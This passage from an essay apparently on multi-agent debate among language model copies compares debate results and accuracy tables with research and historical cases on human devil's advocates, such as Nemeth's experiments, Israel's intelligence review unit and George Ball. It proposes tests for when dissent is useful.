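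Untrained models often don't meet that condition, as the GPT-4o agents' confidence shows. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the copies with a reward for accurate confidence. The reward was proportional to log(w) when the answer was right and log(1 − w) when it was wrong, where w is the stated confidence converted to a probability. An agent that is right 70% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating 70%.

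The table gives average accuracy over six tests.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on five answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Plain debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both changes | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Varied answers, trained without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Both changes put debate ahead of the vote, which it had trailed, but only by about two points. The comparison also favours debate, because the copies were trained on four of the six tests, the varied start used ten samples, and five rounds of debate take far more compute than five answers. The last row is a fairer test of confidence, since those copies were also trained to choose among their peers' answers. Adding confidence to that training raised Qwen's score by 2.0 points and Llama's by 0.9.

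Varied answers alone lowered accuracy on the full MMLU test by about two points for both models. In ordinary debates, the variety of the first answers barely correlated with how much debate helped (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama). The evidence is stronger for trained confidence than for varied answers, but training confidence requires access to the model's weights.

### Choosing who reads whom

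Removing names from the messages is a mild limit on what agents see, and removing some of the messages is a stronger one. In the standard procedure, each of five agents reads messages from the other four, so every round delivers 20 messages, and a lone dissenter reads the whole majority's messages at once.

Yoa and colleagues' leader-and-supporter system avoids this by showing an uncertain leader one peer at a time. The system uses token probabilities to detect uncertainty, and these tracked accuracy. Answers to competition problems were right 85.5% of the time when their least likely token had a probability of at least 99%, and 50.9% of the time when that probability was below 50%.

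A single run of this system matched or slightly outperformed a vote over seven answers. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500, it scored 87.2%, 0.8 points above the vote, and used about a fifth of the tokens. With GPT-4.1 mini, it led by 1.9 points on the hardest MATH problems and tied with the vote on variants of school problems. Its main benefit is therefore that it uses fewer tokens. The system can't correct a mistake the leader makes confidently, because no peer sees it. Yoa and colleagues' figures imply that about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong.

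Another approach keeps the agents equal but changes the links between them after every round. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to decide which peers each agent should read. Its only input is how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, not the question. A second network adjusts the randomness of each agent's sampling. Both networks learn from whether the team's final answer is right, while the language model stays unchanged.

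The table compares this method with others for Qwen3-8B, with results averaged over four mathematics tests and four tests of knowledge and reasoning. The copies had different personas, but the vote over 16 answers used one persona at a time.

| Method | Mathematics | Tokens | Other questions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, 3 answers | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Vote, 16 answers | 66.6% | 23,700 | 66.9% | 11,900 |
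| Plain debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| CortexDebate | 63.5% | 43,200 | 67.2% | 26,500 |
| Trained links | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

CortexDebate also uses sparse links, but it chooses them by the agents' confidence and did worse than a vote over three answers. Fewer links are therefore not enough if the software picks them using a poor signal. The trained links beat that vote by 7.1 points in mathematics and 5.5 on the other questions, the largest gain over a vote for any of these methods.

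The size of the gain is hard to explain, because a network whose only input is similarities can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. It may have learned when a minority should stop reading the majority, but some of the improvement may come from the changes in sampling. Performance fell when Wu and colleagues let every agent read every peer, and also when they removed all the links. The version without links resembles the self-reflection control, so its lower performance suggests that the selected messages helped.

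The gain also differed between tests. It was 13.0 points on GSM-Hard and 11.0 on MATH-500, but only one problem out of 30 on AIME and 1.0 point on GSM8K, where the vote was already right 93% of the time. On three mathematics tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% with the method and 49.3% with plain debate. Wu and colleagues report no vote for the newer models, so the method's advantage over counting their first answers is unknown.

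## Comparison with devil's advocates in human organisations

Pope Sixtus V created the post popularly known as the devil's advocate in the late sixteenth century (Marchio, *Analytical Tradecraft*, 2023). When the Catholic Church considered declaring someone a saint, this official argued against it in writing, and the candidate's supporters had to answer the objections before the case could proceed. The post lasted until 1983. In *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), a Hebrew history of a similar post in Israeli intelligence, Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza cite the surge in new saints after 1983 as a sign of what happens without such a filter. But the Church simplified the whole procedure at the same time, so the surge doesn't show how many cases the advocate would have stopped.

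The modern argument for the role owes much to the psychologist Irving Janis, who popularised the word "groupthink" in the 1970s. He used it for cases where the members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that it overrides their effort to assess the alternatives realistically. Macmillan's *Resist Groupthink*, from a textbook, defines it more loosely as accepting information and ideas without critical analysis. Janis's list of symptoms included members censoring their own doubts and the group taking their silence for agreement. One of his remedies was to make someone devil's advocate at every meeting. He based the theory mainly on case studies of American foreign policy failures, and cases chosen because they ended badly can't show how often close-knit groups decide well.

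Copies of a language model have no friendships to protect, but some withhold an answer, which is similar to self-censorship. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, however, most of the newer models also gave the majority's answer in private. Janis's theory of groupthink also describes people who had doubts or could have had them. It doesn't cover mistakes that copies may share before they exchange any messages.

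### The case for assigned critics

Most of the favourable evidence comes from laboratory studies that compare three methods of making business decisions. In devil's advocacy, part of the group attacks a proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also propose a rival plan. In the consensus method, everyone discusses the problem until they agree.

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in 1986. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote down a recommendation and the assumptions behind it, and the other half tried to find everything wrong with it. The first half then revised the plan, and the cycle continued until both halves could accept the result. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out the best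 assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were happier, more willing to go on working together and more inclined to accept their group's decision.

In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) compared each group's work with the average of what its members produced as individuals. Groups that used either conflict method did significantly better than that average, and consensus groups did not. Schweiger and Sandberg concluded that structured conflict makes better use of each member's abilities.

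This explanation counts against transferring the method to copies of one model, because copies with the same tools all have the same abilities. The method was also compared with a low standard, the average member, which a plain vote among copies often beats too. Debate has struggled to beat that vote. But a vote doesn't work for business plans, so a structured critique may be more useful there than its results on multiple-choice questions suggest.

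Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy improved decisions compared with relying on an expert's unchallenged recommendation. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe past research as favouring both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry over the expert approach. Fjermestad, in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies since 1969. Much of this research took place in laboratories, where participants don't have to live with the plan's consequences or keep working together. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, recruited fast-advancing middle managers but still studied them in a laboratory.

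### Does it matter whether the dissenter means it?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued for years that it does. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third, person B, either agreed as well or argued for a high award. Some participants learned that B truly favoured the high award, and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate, but B's arguments were the same in both versions. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

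In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report that an earlier study compared authentic dissenters with devil's advocates and found that the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to bolster the view they started with. In their own experiment, they counted and rated the solutions people produced when faced with authentic dissent or one of three versions of the devil's advocate. The others knew that the advocate held the assigned position in one version, knew that the advocate held the opposite position in another, and didn't know the advocate's own position in the third. Authentic dissent produced more and better solutions than any of the three. Varol (2018), summarising this research, writes that groups with an appointed devil's advocate showed little meaningful advantage in original thinking over groups with no dissenter.

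The most surprising result came from the version with the sincere advocate, who believed the objection and was known by the others to believe it. The objection still helped less than it would have without the role, so the label itself seems to remove some of the benefit. One possible reason, which Nemeth gives in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

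Nemeth's results are compatible with Schweiger's. Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one, whereas Schweiger and colleagues compared an assigned critic with no critic. They also measured different things. In Nemeth's procedure, the critic stated a view that the others could ignore. In Schweiger's experiments, half the group were critics, and the plan was not finished until they accepted it. A group in which everybody agrees has no sincere dissenter, so an assigned critic with the power to block a decision may be its best option.

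Designers of debate systems can hide the devil's advocate role, because an agent knows that its opponent has a role only if the prompt says so. Qian hid the instruction to object, and the objections still changed few answers.

### The Israeli review unit

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli military intelligence (Aman) had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to support an invasion, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. A commission of inquiry found that Aman had ample warning and disregarded it because it didn't fit these beliefs (Hanauer and Connell, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, 2024).

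Aman then set up a department with considerable formal powers to challenge its own assessments. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes an office staffed by experienced officers whom the analysts respected. It regularly criticised the analysts' work and sent papers arguing against their conclusions directly to the head of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers. It also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considered unlikely. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusions, and senior officers did not criticise those who did.

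Until the year before, Kuperwasser had headed Aman's research division, whose work the office reviewed, so this is an insider's favourable account. He does admit that analysts seldom wrote the memos, and suggests that the official assessment may already have included their opinions. Analysts may also have doubted that a memo would achieve anything, or that writing one was safe.

INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza's history, reports that the department's effectiveness rose and fell over five decades with the trust that the head of Aman placed in its chief. One head of Aman turned it into a civilian body. Attempts to set up something similar in the other intelligence services had little success. A reviewer is supposed to unsettle the analysts, but doing so harms relations with them, and a reviewer whom the analysts avoid no longer hears what they are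 working on. Sternberg and colleagues themselves report that many people, including heads of intelligence research bodies, doubt the mechanism.

By 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Israeli leaders now believed that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza and lacked the ability to mount a large attack. The head of the unit disagreed, and argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. Hanauer and Connell, who rely largely on press reports, list the warnings:

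- written arguments to senior policy and military officials on 21 and 26 September
- a speech to an intelligence branch meeting on 26 September
- a presentation to the head of military intelligence on 27 September

The first known request from a senior leader for an analysis sceptical of the prevailing view came on the morning of 7 October, a few hours before Hamas attacked.

A larger staff might not have helped, since Hanauer and Connell doubt that any level of resources would have persuaded the leadership. The warnings had reached the right people, but Kuperwasser describes no requirement for those people to reply to a memo or to say what evidence would change their minds.

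Leaders have some reason to ignore a devil's advocate. An office whose job is to oppose the prevailing view will warn of war whenever most analysts think war is unlikely. Suppose it writes ten such papers a year, and a real surprise occurs once in ten years. Then about one paper in a hundred is right, and a general who ignores them all will almost always have been correct to do so. The public knows about the warnings of September 2023 because the attack happened, but nobody has published a count of the unit's mistaken alarms. Sternberg and colleagues avoid this problem by judging the unit on whether it makes the analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, not on how often it is right. That standard is reasonable for improving analysis over the years, but it doesn't help a decision-maker judge whether a particular warning is correct.

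Other people had better evidence. Soldiers who watched the border through cameras, most of them young women, reported that Hamas was rehearsing an attack. Their superiors dismissed the reports, and one commander threatened a soldier with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". A sergeant in signals intelligence wrote that Hamas forces had already practised the plan, and a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary. The devil's advocate unit had access to the leadership but mainly reviewed what others had collected, while the soldiers who had seen the preparations themselves had neither access nor protection.

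People who raise warnings may still lack protection. *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) describes a report by the October Council in which soldiers and security officials say that personnel are afraid to raise warnings. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) lists groupthink among the patterns of 1973 that returned before 2023, although Israel had spent decades studying that failure.

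### George Ball and tolerated dissent

George Ball, the second-ranking official in the US State Department, opposed the war in Vietnam from inside the government. In October 1964 he wrote a memorandum of more than sixty pages that questioned the assumptions behind American policy. At a White House meeting on 21 July 1965, he argued against sending more troops. President Lyndon Johnson questioned him and let him make his case. A week later, Johnson announced an increase from 75,000 soldiers to 125,000.

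James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy in the same administration, called this the domestication of dissenters in a 1968 *Atlantic* article. In his account, Ball's colleagues encouraged him to become their in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and asked him from time to time to give his views. Ball could then feel that he had fought for what was right, and his colleagues that they had heard the opposing case, while the escalation continued.

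This is the classic description of ritual dissent, in which people voice opposition because the procedure requires it but can't change the decision. Yet Ball's dissent was authentic, and other people turned it into a role. In his memoirs he wrote that Johnson had called him a "devil's advocate" to explain away his opposition when people outside the government heard about it, and he resented writers who took it for an exercise. Nemeth and colleagues' sincere devil's advocate was in much the same position, as a real dissenter who had been given a role.

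It is harder to establish that Ball's dissent could not have changed the decision, because Johnson may have listened with an open mind and found the other advisers more convincing. An operator can rerun a debate among copies without the dissenter, or with a better argument, to see whether the result differs, which a historian can't do with Johnson's meeting.

### Five conditions and how to test them

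The experiments and the two cases suggest five conditions for useful dissent. Nobody has tested all five together, on people or on models, but each can be tested in a team of copies.

- **Separate information.** The dissenter knows something that the others don't. To test this, take the extra information away and see whether the benefit of the dissent disappears.
- **A view actually held.** The dissenter would take the position without being told to. To test this, ask the question many times without the instruction and count how often the dissenting answer appears.
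- **Protection.** The dissenter can keep objecting without being worn down or punished. To test this, compare the answers it gives before the exchange, in public afterwards and in private afterwards.
- **Access.** Whoever makes the decision receives the objection in full.
- **A duty to answer.** The decision can't go ahead until someone has dealt with the objection. To test whether this has any effect, supply some objections that are valid and others that only sound valid, and compare how often each changes the decision.

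The table applies these conditions to the main remedies in their usual form.

| Condition | Assigned opponent | Mixed models | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate information | No, unless it gets its own documents or tools | Partly, through different training | Rarely, and not if it is a copy reading the transcript |
| A view actually held | No, except by coincidence | Yes, when the first answers differ | Yes, if it can reject every debater's answer |
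| Protection | Yes, the prompt holds it to its position | No, each model can give in | Mostly, since it answers to no majority |
| Access | Its peers read it, but a final vote doesn't | The same | Complete, as it makes the decision |
| A duty to answer | No | No | Only if the prompt demands it |

No remedy meets all five conditions. Assigned opponents have protection but not sincerity, and mixed models have the reverse. An operator could easily combine the two by taking first answers from different models, finding one that disagrees, telling that model to defend its own answer, and having a judge respond to each of its points. The models would still lack separate information, which may be the most important of the five conditions.

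Human experiments support that suspicion. In Garold Stasser and William Titus's original hidden-profile experiment in 1985, disagreement at the start of the discussion did not help groups find the best option. A dissenter did help in some later experiments, but the experimenters had given that person all the facts, so the benefit may have come from knowledge rather than opposition. The Israeli soldiers' reports were also valuable for the knowledge they contained. A copy assigned to object could get the same advantage by reading a document that the others haven't read or by repeating a measurement itself.

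### What copies can do that people can't

Copies have several advantages over people as dissenters. They have no careers, so a commander cannot threaten them with a court martial. Disagreements also leave no grudges between them, because an operator can start every question with fresh contexts. In the business experiments, groups that had to argue were less happy than consensus groups, and Israeli reviewers risked losing the analysts' cooperation. An operator can also run one reviewer for every analyst, whereas the Israeli unit was far too small to go through the material it was meant to check. However, reviewers with the same weights will often overlook the same things.

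Unlike a human committee, an operator can search for a sincere dissenter by running more copies of the model, even when the first few all agree. Suppose a model gives a certain minority answer 5% of the time. Five copies will all miss it 77% of the time, but 45 copies have a 90% chance of producing it at least once. The copy that produces it will have its own reasoning for the answer, which nobody told it to invent.

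Such dissent is weaker than a human dissenter's, however. A person like Ball holds a view for years and can defend it against new arguments. The copy that gave the rare answer has the same weights as the 95% that gave another, and it might well give the majority answer if asked again. Its answer could also be just a slip. The dissent is authentic in that the copy wasn't assigned to disagree, but the operator learns mainly that the model doesn't entirely rule out the answer.

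Having nothing to lose doesn't protect dissent among copies either. They still give in to majorities, perhaps because training rewards agreeableness or because they treat repetition as evidence. Traces of a copy's original reasoning may survive inside the model, as in silent dissent, without affecting its vote. The operator has to protect dissent through the procedure, for instance by counting each copy's first answer regardless of what it says later.

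A prompt can remove opposition as easily as it can create it. Mansuri and colleagues' cohesion instruction told agents in a few words to defer to the emerging consensus. A head of Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, who disliked criticism could shrink the unit that produced it, but the unit's last civilian kept writing memos. A copy won't keep objecting after its instructions change unless its training makes it do so. If the person who writes the prompt also wants a particular answer, that person decides how independent the opposition can be.

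Shared blind spots are a disadvantage of using copies, but people share blind spots too, so the difference is easy to exaggerate. Milshtein, once head of Aman's department for Palestinian affairs, told a journalist that the army, the domestic security service and civilian leaders from across the political spectrum had all accepted the mistaken view of Hamas. Those people had different educations, careers and interests, and worked in separate organisations. Models from different companies also share many errors. The dissenters in 2023 often differed from others in their position and the information it gave them, and an operator can create an equivalent difference among copies of a single model by giving them different evidence.

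### Telling ritual dissent from useful dissent

Operators can rerun a decision, so they can test whether an opponent matters. They can take questions with known answers on which all the copies agree, add the opponent, and count how often the team changes its answer.

Suppose a team is unanimously wrong on 200 questions and unanimously right on another 200. If the opponent changes two answers in each set, its dissent is ritual. If it changes 60 in each set, it has influence but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and in practice it would do harm because unanimous teams are usually right. If it changes 60 of the wrong answers and three of the right ones, it is useful, though less than it seems. With 18 right answers for every wrong one, as in Wang and colleagues' mixed team, 1,900 unanimous questions would include 100 errors. The opponent would correct 30 of them and overturn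 27 of the 1,800 right answers, a net gain of three.

A written reply to each objection cannot replace this test. Batra and colleagues found that language models readily explain answers they had already settled on. A judge told to answer an objection may therefore produce a fluent dismissal of a valid point. Johnson's advisers could also answer Ball's objections. A reply is more useful when someone can check it, for example when it is a program that now passes the test the opponent said it would fail.

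Nobody seems to have run the same dissent experiment on people and on language models. Nemeth's design would suit this, because the arguments were scripted and only the description of the dissenter changed. Researchers could give copies of a model the same objection, presented either as a peer's own conclusion or as an assigned role, and include a control in which copies reflect on their own answers. If the label made no difference, assigned dissent would not have one of the disadvantages among copies that it has among people. Finding a real mistake would still depend on the knowledge available to the dissenting copy.
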